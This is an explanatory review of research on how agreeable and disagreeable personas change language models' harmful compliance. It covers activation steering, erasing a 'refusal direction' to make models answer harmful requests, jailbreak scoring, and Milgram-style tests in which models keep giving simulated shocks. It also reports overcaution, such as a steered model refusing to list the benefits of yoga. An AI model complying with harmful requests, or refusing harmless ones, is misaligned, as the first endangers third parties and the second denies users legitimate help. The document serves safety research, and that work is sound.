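# Agreeable and Disagreeable Personas and Harmful Compliance in Language Models

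## Refusal, harmful compliance and the two explanations

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do most of what people ask and to decline when the answer would help someone do harm. Developers and customers also give models personalities, such as a warm companion or a villain in a game. A growing body of research examines how a personality changes the likelihood that a model will decline harmful requests.

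Suppose a user asks for a letter that will trick an elderly neighbour out of her savings. One model says it would love to help, compliments the idea and writes the letter. Another scoffs that fraud laws are for timid people and writes an equally good letter. The neighbour is in the same danger either way, but the replies call for opposite fixes, because the first model seems too eager to please and the second seems to lack regard for other people. Does making a model more agreeable weaken refusal more than making it less agreeable?

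Refusal means declining a request because carrying it out would cause harm. Harmful compliance means giving usable help with a request that the model should have refused. Most experiments measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge, usually another model, marks the reply as unsafe. This measure is slightly looser because an unsafe reply may not be usable, and that difference matters when a persona changes how a model writes.

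Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the standard set of traits for describing human personality, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. It covers warmth, trust, cooperation and yielding to others, and psychologists divide it into narrower facets. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its agreeable persona as sympathetic, kind, warm, cooperative, trusting and generous.

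*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), drawing on research with people, associates low agreeableness with suspicion, unfriendliness and even manipulation. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) associates it with scepticism, directness and resistance to social pressure. Both descriptions have support in psychology, but they have opposite implications for safety, since a sceptic should be harder to talk into helping with fraud, while a manipulator may see nothing wrong with it. High agreeableness is just as ambiguous, because kindness extends to people a request could harm, while trust and cooperation go first to the person making it.

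### Two routes and a third possibility

One explanation for harmful compliance is that the model is disposed to please or trust the user. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* opens by warning of severe consequences when empathetic models validate users instead of challenging harmful inputs. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) suggests that because agreeable people cooperate and avoid conflict, a model imitating them may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Helping with a fraud would then be a more serious case of sycophancy.

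On the defiant route, a model complies because it is disposed to reject rules or disregard harm. Li and colleagues say that most earlier safety work implicitly assumed this route, treating reckless and manipulative characters as dangerous and cooperative ones as safe. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for example, harmful compliance rose as the experimenters strengthened an "evil" character.

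In both explanations, "disposition" is shorthand for a pattern in what the model writes and in the computation behind it. Neither explanation requires the model to have feelings.

Another possible explanation is that pushing a model away from its usual character in any direction may weaken refusal, because developers train refusal mostly while the model is acting as a helpful assistant. Li and colleagues saw a hint of this when they pushed one model hard and it gave unsafe replies to 28.8 per cent of harmful requests, even with a neutral persona.

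The three explanations make different predictions. The neutral baseline for comparison is the same model with no persona or with one described as average on every trait.

| Explanation | Agreeable model | Disagreeable model | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging route | Complies more than the baseline | Complies less than the baseline | Compliance rises with trust in the user |
| Defiant route | Complies less than the baseline | Complies more than the baseline | Compliance rises with contempt for rules or victims |
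| Any push | Complies more than the baseline | Complies more than the baseline | Unrelated traits and random pushes have a similar effect |

Two complications make these predictions harder to test. First, both routes could operate at once. Both the agreeable and disagreeable personas would then comply with more harmful requests than the baseline, just as they would if any push away from the neutral persona increased compliance. Only a push unrelated to agreeableness can distinguish these cases. Second, a well-trained model may leave no room for improvement. With its neutral persona, Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model that Li and colleagues studied most closely, gave unsafe replies to 3.3 per cent of harmful requests. A disagreeable version could hardly do better, so failing to see the improvement that the obliging route predicts would be only weak evidence against that route.

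### How researchers put a trait into a model

The simplest method is a prompted persona, a description of a character that the experimenter places before the conversation. Li and colleagues used a prompt of about fifty words that listed the adjectives for the chosen trait, described the model as average in other respects and told it to express the character consistently. Their neutral prompt describes a balanced assistant that is neither high nor low on any trait. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) likewise compares prompts for each Big Five trait with a neutral prompt. The method works on any model that accepts instructions, but its weakness is that the trait words also have everyday meanings. A model may treat "kind" as an instruction not to hurt anyone, and a safer score would then reflect instruction-following as much as personality.

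Activation steering bypasses the wording. As a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the vector v, to the activations h while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push. To find the trait direction v, Li and colleagues built 200 pairs of sentences, matched for length, topic and grammar, in which one sentence expressed the high pole of the trait and the other the low. They ran each pair through the model, recorded the activations at the last token, subtracted the low-pole activations from the high-pole ones, averaged the differences and scaled the average to length one. To steer towards the low pole, they reversed the sign of v. The pushes towards agreeableness and disagreeableness are therefore exact opposites, which no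 pair of prompts can guarantee. If adding v shifts a model away from refusal, subtracting it should, to a first approximation, shift the model towards refusal, so a rise in compliance at both poles would suggest that the size of the push is partly responsible.

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. It changes the model's weights, so its effects persist without any prompt or added vector. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on statements from personality questionnaires, with an instruction to agree or disagree with each as a self-description. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* uses dialogues in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm, so the model practises responding to disagreeable people rather than being disagreeable itself. Extra training can also disrupt refusal for reasons unrelated to personality,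 so the fairest comparison is a copy of the model trained for the same amount on neutral text.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can look for refusal inside a model in much the same way as they look for a trait. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded a model's activations just after each instruction ended. They then subtracted one average from the other:

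r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions to get a set of candidate directions. They kept the one that best switched refusal off when erased and on when added, while disturbing other behaviour least. Erasing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it: h' = h − (h·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one.

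In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found them distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear questions. A review of the field in *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model may therefore represent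 a request as harmful and comply anyway. That would fit defiance well, but it would also fit a model that puts pleasing the user first. If a model complied out of misplaced trust, one would instead expect its representation of harm to weaken.

Researchers can study how a persona trait affects refusal by measuring the angle between the trait direction and the refusal direction. If the agreeableness vector points partly against refusal, adding it will tend to weaken refusal, whatever "agreeable" means in English. This overlap could produce the pattern that the obliging route predicts without anything we could call eagerness.

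### Scoring compliance

Persona experiments produce thousands of replies, and researchers seldom read them all. The cheapest alternative is keyword matching. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a list of 30 such phrases to about 215,000 replies at no cost. This method misclassifies a reply that apologises and then helps in full as a refusal, and nonsense that contains none of the phrases as a successful attack.

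Automatic judges can have high error rates when classifying attacks as successful or failed. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two such judges with the majority view of three human experts. The keyword judge matched the experts on 62 per cent of replies and labelled more than half of the failed attacks successful. GPT-4, given written instructions, matched the experts on 92 per cent.

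A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard, made by Meta. A classifier can recognise harmful content behind an apology, but it doesn't measure whether the user got help. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can be toxic without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be polite. This could bias comparisons between personas by making a rude character look more dangerous than it is and a courteous one less. Li and colleagues also found that Llama Guard often marked incoherent output from strongly steered models as unsafe because fragments of harmful content were scattered through it.

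Graded judges try to measure usefulness directly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a language model decide whether a reply was a refusal and then rate how specific and how convincing it was, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of zero to refusals and to replies with nothing specific or convincing in them. In one of the paper's examples, a model swears, gleefully announces that it will help, and then only breaks the user's question into pieces. Two older scoring methods rated this reply a complete success for the attacker, while StrongREJECT scored it zero. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, keyword matching overstated success by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

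Style can still affect a capable judge's verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, placed an apology in front of otherwise unchanged replies and asked eleven language models which version was safer. Most preferred the version with the apology, and one did so almost every time. The same bias could make an agreeable persona's harmful replies seem safer if it apologizes while complying.

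Role-play may also make compliance harder for judges to detect. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had several judges classify the same 900 replies as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. One small judge found no compliance where the reference judge found 128 cases, most of which the small judge labelled as evasion. The two still agreed on 78 per cent of the replies, because most were plain refusals. Bin Safi suspects that fictional framing and disclaimers caused the small judge's errors, and both are common in replies written in character.

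It is safest to report several measures and count incoherent text separately. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) sorts replies into refusals, harmful answers and a remainder it calls degenerate. One set of steered replies shows why this is useful. Llama Guard marked 42 per cent of them unsafe, but their average StrongREJECT score was only 0.07 out of 1.

### From a rate to a reason

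Even a perfect score would not show why a model complied. The two letters to the neighbour would count the same in a table of attack success rates. Three other kinds of evidence can help distinguish the two explanations.

Tone is the easiest evidence to collect. Li and colleagues noticed in steered replies that one agreeable and conscientious persona presented harmful requests as legitimate tasks and answered them thoroughly, which seems to fit the explanation that models comply to be obliging. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences*, a judge rated how evil each reply sounded without being told which condition it came from. But a model told to be warm will sound warm whatever made it comply, so tone is most informative when it doesn't match the assigned persona.

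Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace may show whether the model identified the harm, recalled a rule or justified helping. Li and colleagues counted sentences of each kind by matching word patterns and treat the counts as rough clues. The trace also may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Intervention gives stronger evidence about cause. If a persona has weakened refusal, researchers can erase the persona's direction from the activations and see whether refusal returns, then erase a random direction as a control. Zhong and Li ran this test on a "compliant" persona, and refusal came back only when they erased the persona's own direction, which ties the loss of refusal to that direction. The direction may not represent eagerness to please, however, because that depends on the text used to build it. Zhong and Li used instructions to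 give full, direct answers and never withhold information, with no mention of warmth or trust.

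## Where refusal falls among the Big Five traits

Agreeableness averages several facets, some of which raise the chance of refusing a harmful request while others lower it. A manipulator and a sceptic can therefore both score low on it, and a model's overall agreeableness doesn't predict whether it will refuse.

### The six facets

In the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, the most widely used Big Five questionnaire, people rate 240 statements on a five-point scale. *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness* (1991) introduced the questionnaire's six facets of agreeableness: trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness.

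Trust and compliance make a model more likely to give in. Trust is the belief that other people are sincere and mean well, so a trusting model would tend to accept a user's innocent explanation. Compliance here means yielding in a conflict, which is narrower than doing what one is asked. *the thirty facets of the big five*, a blogger's guide based on a book about the inventory, describes people high in compliance as crumbling as soon as someone disagrees with them. A model like that might refuse at first and relent when the user complained. Modesty also makes giving in slightly more likely, because refusing someone means putting one's own judgement above theirs.

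Straightforwardness should make refusal more likely, at least when the request involves deceit. People high in this facet tell the truth and don't flatter or manipulate others, so they would be reluctant to help with fraud and unlikely to be sycophantic, even though researchers often trace sycophancy to agreeableness. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* treats directness as a sign of low agreeableness, whereas the NEO inventory counts frankness towards high agreeableness.

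Altruism is concern for other people's welfare, and tender-mindedness is a readiness to be moved by their suffering. Either trait could favour refusing or complying, depending on whether the model gives more weight to the user or to the person the request would hurt. That person is usually absent from the conversation, while the user can describe their own troubles at length.

### Compassion and politeness

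People who score high on one facet of agreeableness tend to score high on the others, but some facets are more closely correlated. In *Between Facets and Domains*, DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007) analysed the answers of 481 American adults to the NEO inventory and a second long questionnaire, which together had 15 scales for agreeableness. Factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together, sorted these scales into two groups. DeYoung and colleagues called one compassion, meaning emotional concern for others, and the other politeness, meaning respect for other people's wishes and restraint from aggression. The two correlated at 0.54, so many people score high on one but not the other.

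This split separates feeling from manners, but it doesn't separate refusing from giving in. Compliance and straightforwardness, which favour opposite responses to a request for help with fraud, both belong mainly to politeness, with loadings (a measure of how closely a scale follows its group) of 0.71 and 0.67. Altruism and trust are tied about equally to both groups. DeYoung and colleagues' later questionnaire measures politeness with statements such as "Respect authority" and, scored in reverse, "Take advantage of others". A polite model might refuse to help cheat a neighbour because cheating takes advantage of her, or because it treats the developer as the authority. It might help if it treats the user as the authority instead.

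Compassion seems to matter more when the victim is a third party. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* (2017), Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie asked 340 people to divide ten points between themselves and a partner. Politer people gave more (a correlation of 0.20), but compassion did not predict giving once the analysis controlled for politeness. Half of the participants then watched one player divide points with a powerless recipient and could spend their own points to compensate them. Compassion predicted how much they spent (0.27) better than politeness did (0.11).

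A harmful request, like the game, involves a wrongdoer, a victim and someone who could intervene, but nobody in the game asked the onlooker to help the wrongdoer. The correlations are small, and other games produced different results. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) used games without a third party. Politeness predicted kindness to a partner in every game and compassion did not, even when giving cost nothing.

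### Duty and honesty

Some reasons for refusing fall under conscientiousness rather than agreeableness. The NEO inventory puts dutifulness, which means doing what one's principles require, under conscientiousness. DeYoung and colleagues measure part of conscientiousness with the item "See that rules are observed". A model that refuses because a rule forbids the request is therefore showing conscientiousness, whether or not it cares about the victim.

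The defiant route involves both disregard for harm, which is mostly low agreeableness, and contempt for rules, which is mostly low conscientiousness. An experiment that lowers only agreeableness may leave the model's respect for rules intact and so test only half of the explanation. High conscientiousness doesn't guarantee refusal, because a dutiful assistant may treat following the user's instructions as its duty. In some obedience experiments, conscientious and agreeable people went further than others in hurting a stranger when instructed to.

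Other traits contribute too. The NEO facet of openness to values includes a willingness to question authority, so a rebellious character may be high in openness as well as low in conscientiousness. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that conformity with moral norms combines high agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability with low extraversion and openness. If refusal resembles that kind of conformity, it involves all five traits.

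The HEXACO model, the main rival to the Big Five, divides personality differently. It has six traits, which psychologists derived from studies of personality words in European and Asian languages, and its additional trait is honesty-humility. According to Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, people high in this trait avoid manipulating others for gain and feel little temptation to break rules. The trait's fairness facet is an unwillingness to take advantage of individuals or society, which is close to describing a refusal to help with fraud. Flattery falls at the low end of its sincerity facet, so a model that flatters users to win their approval would be low in honesty-humility, even if it sounded pleasant.

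HEXACO agreeableness keeps forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility and patience. These mostly concern how someone treats the person they are dealing with, especially a difficult one. Lee and Ashton describe people high in flexibility as accommodating others' suggestions "even when these may be unreasonable". The prediction is much clearer for this version of the trait. A model high in it should give in more often, as the obliging route implies. A model low in it would be stubborn, critical and quick to anger, but not necessarily callous.

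Concern for victims does not clearly belong to any one trait in the HEXACO model. Lee and Ashton measure altruism on a separate scale that falls between the main traits. *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* reports that studies of personality words place sympathy and soft-heartedness sometimes with honesty-humility, sometimes with agreeableness and sometimes with emotionality.

In the 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues, politeness correlated almost equally with honesty-humility (0.52) and HEXACO agreeableness (0.49), but those two correlated with each other at only 0.27. Politeness thus combines a reluctance to exploit people with a willingness to put up with them. DeYoung and colleagues doubt that psychology needs a sixth trait, because politeness already covers much of honesty-humility. Even if they are right, research on refusal needs to distinguish the two tendencies, since reluctance to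 exploit people makes a language model less willing to help with exploitation, while willingness to put up with them makes it more likely to give in to pressure.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model to find out where his former partner lives. He sounds upset and says he only wants to return her belongings. She has moved away and blocked his number. In the table, each response scores +1 if it expresses a facet towards the person concerned, −1 if it goes against the facet and 0 if the facet has little bearing. The scores are judgements based on the facet definitions, not experimental measurements.

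| Facet | Refusing: towards the user | Refusing: towards the former partner | Complying: towards the user | Complying: towards the former partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −1, doubts his reason | +1, assumes she had good reason to block him | +1, believes him | −1, discounts her reasons |
| Straightforwardness | +1, says no openly | 0 | 0 | −1, goes behind her back |
| Altruism | −1, withholds help | +1, protects her | +1, helps him | −1, puts her at risk |
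| Compliance | −1, risks an argument | +1, respects her wish for no contact | +1, avoids an argument | −1, overrides her wish |
| Modesty | −1, puts its judgement above his | 0 | +1, defers to his judgement | 0 |
| Tender-mindedness | −1, resists his distress | +1, responds to her likely fear | +1, responds to his distress | −1, ignores her likely fear |
| Total | −4 | +4 | +5 | −5 |

Refusing is disagreeable towards the user and agreeable towards the former partner, and complying is the reverse. To decide which response is more agreeable overall, we need to know how much each person counts. Let w be the weight on the former partner, with the user's weight fixed at 1:

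refusing = −4 + 4w

complying = 5 − 5w

Refusing scores higher than complying when w is greater than 1, and lower when w is less than 1. Someone could reasonably dispute individual scores. For example, helping the user might land him in court, so altruism towards him could favour refusing. Reversing those two scores lowers the threshold to 5/9, but which option scores higher still depends on w.

Most people would give the former partner far more weight, since she could lose her safety and he would lose only the chance to return some belongings. That is a moral judgement about the stakes, which an agreeableness score doesn't provide. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) contains an unintended example. The open model Llama 3.3 70B answered a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. As the television mob boss Tony Soprano, it disagreed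 with the statement "I feel little concern for others", citing loyalty to family and friends. That answer raises his agreeableness score, but it is little evidence of how he would treat a stranger.

### Four characters

We can make clearer predictions by separating concern for the people a request would hurt from willingness to yield to the user. This gives four characters:

| Character | First response to the tracking request | If the user insists |
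|---|---|---|
| Caring and yielding | Refuses if the danger is obvious, but may believe the story about the belongings | Often gives in |
| Caring and firm | Refuses, and may suggest returning the belongings through a friend | Still refuses |
| Callous and yielding | Helps | Keeps helping, and adds whatever else he asks for |
| Callous and defiant | May help because a rule forbids it, or decline because it dislikes taking orders | May become ruder without becoming more helpful |

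The two yielding characters both comply to oblige the user, but an experimenter could tell them apart by making the harm more explicit. If the user admitted that his former partner was afraid of him, the caring character should refuse more often, while the callous one should keep helping. Having the user insist without adding any information would test firmness instead.

The callous and defiant character is the hardest to predict because it could defy either the rules, which raises harmful compliance, or the user, which lowers the attack success rate. A judge would mark a reply like "find her yourself" as safe, although it isn't strictly a refusal because concern about harm played no part in it. A rude persona could therefore look safe in an experiment and still help a user who made the request sound like an act of rebellion.

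Researchers rarely build these four characters separately. For instance, the six adjectives in Li and colleagues' agreeable persona mix facets that could have opposite effects on compliance. Sympathetic, kind and generous belong with compassion, and so could protect a victim. Cooperative belongs mainly with politeness, and together with trusting it favours accepting the user's account and doing what he asks. Warm is harder to place, because warmth is part of extraversion in the NEO inventory, but in the other questionnaire that DeYoung and colleagues used, it is the scale most closely tied to compassion. None of the six adjectives clearly stands for modesty or for straightforwardness, which is the facet most opposed to deceit.

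These adjectives describe the caring and yielding character, and their opposites describe something close to the callous and defiant one. The two personas therefore differ in both concern for victims and willingness to yield. If the agreeable persona complies less often, its compassion may have outweighed its trust, and if it complies more often, the reverse may be true. If both comply equally often, large effects may have cancelled out. Testing a persona described as compassionate but hard to persuade, and another described as indifferent but obliging, would separate these possibilities.

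A longer list of adjectives doesn't by itself separate a trait's facets. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* uses 104 pairs of opposite adjectives. Psychologists had matched these to all thirty NEO facets and added new pairs where a facet had none, so the list covers the traits more evenly. But each prompt joins all the adjectives for one end of a trait into a single sentence, with "extremely" in front of each, so the facets still change together.

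### Applying human trait scales to models

Psychologists have studied the Big Five in people for decades and have measured the reliability of the questionnaires they use. Models also respond to trait descriptions in an orderly way. *Psychometric Personality Shaping* checks its prompts with a 300-item questionnaire and reports that low, medium and high settings have highly predictable effects. The prompts and the questionnaire use similar language, however, which makes this check easier to pass. For example, if a prompt tells a model that it is extremely irresponsible and negligent, the answer to a statement about breaking rules is obvious.

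Frising and Balcells offer stronger evidence that models represent the traits. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it played their fictional characters and used regression to find, for each trait, a direction that predicted the trait score. These directions overlapped little. They also separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, although the researchers had not used those adjectives to find the directions.

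Steering with these directions was less successful. It reliably changed which statements about extraversion the model chose from a fixed list, but it had limited influence on open-ended writing, and other information in the prompt could easily override it. Replying to a harmful request is open-ended writing, so a change in a model's questionnaire answers doesn't show that its refusals will change. Frising and Balcells also note that the same model can seem assertive, cautious or playful after small changes in wording. A single set of self-ratings is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trait.

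More fundamentally, the five traits may not be the right categories for machines. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which a total of 395 people interacted with chatbots or judged them. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from people to machines, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct trait. In the third experiment, a standard human questionnaire gave unreliable scores, and its items formed no interpretable groups. These results concern how people perceive chatbots, which may differ from how chatbots handle harmful requests.

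Dregger and colleagues also describe research that tested questionnaires rewritten for language models. The new items made sense as descriptions of a model, but the answers still didn't fall into the five expected groups. This is an especially serious problem for agreeableness, because psychologists can average its facets only if they tend to occur together, as trust, kindness and accommodation do in people. *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* shows that even in people, the facets relate differently to other outcomes. If the facets are less closely connected in a model, its average agreeableness score is even less useful for predicting whether it will refuse.

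Some researchers have derived traits from models' own responses instead of starting with the Big Five. Dregger and colleagues cite one study that found five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Deference and guardedness sound closer to refusal than any Big Five trait does. But Dregger and colleagues warn that traits found this way may be familiar human ones under new names.

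Even an "average" level of a trait is defined by human standards. As *Psychometric Personality Shaping* notes, training has already given a model a personality, so telling it to be neither high nor low on a trait changes its behaviour. A persona can therefore look harmful compared with an "average" version of the model but harmless compared with the model with no persona, or the other way round.

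Researchers can still use trait words in experiments. They can tell a model to be kind and trusting, count its refusals, and learn how that instruction affects refusal, whether or not the model has an agreeableness trait. The human scales become misleading when someone assumes that a model told to be kind will also be honest because kindness and honesty tend to go together in people.

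## Obedience experiments on people and on models

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, supposedly for a study of memory. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor, but 65 per cent of the volunteers continued to the maximum. In the limited evidence on the Big Five personality traits, agreeable people gave stronger shocks, which gives some support to the idea that a wish to oblige leads to harmful compliance. When researchers ran a similar test on language models prompted with different personas, the agreeable personas stopped first.

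### A television game with electric shocks

*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) studied people who had taken part in what they believed was the pilot of a French game show. Each participant asked a contestant in a closed chamber 27 questions and gave him a shock for every wrong answer, 20 volts stronger each time, up to 460 volts. The contestant, an accomplice, got 24 answers wrong. Participants heard recordings of him grunting, then screaming and begging to stop, before he went silent. If they hesitated, the host urged them to continue up to five times, ending with "what will the audience think?" In the version closest to Milgram's, 81 per cent of participants continued to the 460-volt shock.

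About eight months later, the researchers phoned participants for what looked like an unrelated opinion poll, in which 66 people (35 men and 31 women) rated themselves on 40 adjectives covering the Big Five personality traits. More agreeable people had given stronger shocks (rank correlation 0.26), as had more conscientious people (0.34). The other three traits were not significantly correlated with shock strength. Bègue and colleagues had predicted both correlations, reasoning that agreeable people avoid upsetting others and conscientious people do what the situation seems to require.

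A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how participants ranked, and with 66 people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.47. If the true correlation were 0.26, a study of this size would detect it only a little more than half the time. After adjusting for testing two predicted traits, the agreeableness result (p = 0.039) would no longer meet the usual threshold for significance, though the conscientiousness result (p = 0.006) would. Participants also described their personalities after the game, so having obeyed may have affected their answers. The study doesn't establish how much agreeableness increases obedience, but it makes it unlikely that agreeableness strongly protects people from giving in.

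The findings on rebelliousness are weaker. Participants reported whether they had signed or might sign a petition, and likewise for attending a lawful demonstration, joining an unofficial strike and occupying a building. Scores on this scale correlated significantly with shocks among women (0.38), but not among men (0.01) or in the whole sample (0.20). From the result for just 31 women, Bègue and colleagues conclude that rebellious women gave weaker shocks. But they describe a high score as meaning more activism, so a positive correlation should mean stronger shocks. The most likely explanation is that high scores meant less activism in the analysis. People further to the political right also scored higher, which would be odd if high scores meant more strikes and occupations.

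### Other experiments with people

Two other small experiments did not find the same pattern. Among 39 American undergraduates, agreeableness had no meaningful link with obedience, and the more conscientious students were more reluctant to obey. Zeigler-Hill, Southard and colleagues (2013) found the most reluctance among people who were low in neuroticism but felt worst during the session (*Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience*).

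More recent experiments have mostly measured moral attitudes instead of the Big Five, which makes it easier to separate deference from compassion. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) used real, mildly painful shocks and no deception. The 180 volunteers worked in pairs and took turns shocking each other on orders heard through headphones. Volunteers refused more often if they cared less about respect for authority (a correlation of −0.26) or moral purity (−0.30). The other questionnaires, including one on empathy, showed no clear link to refusal.

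*On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* (2022), which used a similar task in Rwanda and Belgium, found that people refused harmful orders more often if they scored low on submission to authority and high on concern about harm. Agreeableness combines yielding with compassion, so agreeable people have reasons both to obey the experimenter and to spare the victim. This may be why agreeableness predicts obedience weakly and inconsistently.

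Dislike of orders seems to matter less than moral objections in whether people disobey. In a brain-imaging experiment, *When the brain says “No!”* (2024), volunteers who gave moral reasons for disobeying refused more often (0.47). Volunteers who disliked being told what to do showed only a tendency in the same direction (0.31).

### The reversal in models

*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) turned Milgram's experiment into a story with three characters, the Experimenter, the Teacher and the Learner. The opening described the Teacher's personality with adjectives and strong qualifiers such as "extremely". At each stage the model wrote what the Teacher did next, then judged whether the Teacher had stopped or hesitated. If the Teacher hesitated, the Experimenter insisted, and the run ended if more than five demands failed at one stage. The researchers ran each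 personality 50 times on each of three models, all now old. The table gives the average stage at which the Teacher withdrew, so a lower number means earlier refusal.

| Model | Most agreeable | No personality given | Least agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 29.4 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.7 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4 | 24.6 | 27.1 |

In all three models, the most agreeable Teachers withdrew earlier than neutral ones, and the least agreeable rarely withdrew. Every agreeable Teacher written by GPT-4o withdrew before 315 volts, where the Learner stops answering and pounds on the wall. The result held for GPT-4o when the researchers reworded the introduction. Conscientiousness, the better predictor in people, had no significant effect.

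These results fit the predictions of the defiant route and count against the idea that any push away from the neutral persona weakens refusal. But the evidence that disagreeableness increases harm is weaker than the evidence that agreeableness protects against it. Low agreeableness moved the average by only two to five stages, partly because neutral Teachers already went so far that they had little room to go further.

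Results from a different task give some support to the any-push explanation. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked the open model gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups. In one version, the model refused 23.8 per cent of the time with no persona, 2.5 per cent with an agreeable persona and 1.9 per cent with a disagreeable one. Both personas removed most of the refusals, though these may have been excessive caution, since dividing points is fairly harmless.

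Milgram-type studies of newer models have left personality out, so the evidence for the reversal still comes only from the three models that Zakazov and colleagues tested. The newer studies show how much obedience depends on the set-up. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) had eleven open models press buttons numbered 1 to 12. In the plainest condition, only three models pressed the last button in half or more of 30 trials, and the other eight did so once or never. But when the experimenters deleted the models' comments from the conversation history and left only the record of which buttons they had pressed, DeepSeek-V3's final shocks rose from 0 to 18.

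Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern of action is already in their context. If so, some harmful compliance can occur without eagerness to please or contempt for rules. Some models also expressed distress as they kept pressing, so an unhappy tone is poor evidence that a model is about to refuse.

In a Calcalist interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* (2026), Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes much higher obedience. Agents built on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi reached 450 volts in 79 per cent of 80 runs, and afterwards rated the stronger shocks as less moral. When an agent refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which removed one reason to refuse.

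### Explaining the reversal

Zakazov and colleagues suggest that agreeableness acts as a proxy for how "good" or "evil" the Teacher is. On this reading, the model writes a character to match the moral tone of the adjectives. Consistent with this, agreeable Teachers often worried about the Learner, showed remorse and apologised for the shocks. Disagreeable Teachers went on giving shocks, as a villain would, although an uncooperative person might well have defied the Experimenter.

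The models may also have recognised the experiment. Bose tested this with another classic study by Solomon Asch, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3 per cent of trials, sometimes after stating the correct answer. The behaviour of two Llama models barely differed between the two prompts.

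Zakazov and colleagues accept that their models had probably seen Milgram's work in training data. They argue that a story about a third person shows how the model expects such a person to behave, and that a model repeating the approved moral answer would not write Teachers who hardly ever stop. Recognizing the experiment also does not easily explain the direction of the result, since a model that reproduced the published findings on personality would make agreeable Teachers obey more, not less.

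Recognising the experiment could still have exaggerated the effect. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the Milgram story, was also tested in Bose's experiment. With an agreeable persona and the experiment named, it followed the wrong majority in 46.2 per cent of trials with lines, but in only 3.8 per cent of trials with strings of symbols instead. A persona can therefore have a large effect on a famous task and almost none on an unfamiliar one with the same structure. Until someone runs the Milgram story with new roles and a different kind of harm, we can't assume that the reversal extends to ordinary harmful requests. Recognising the experiment seems to affect people less. Almost all of Caspar's volunteers knew about Milgram, and believing that the study was about disobedience was not statistically related to refusing.

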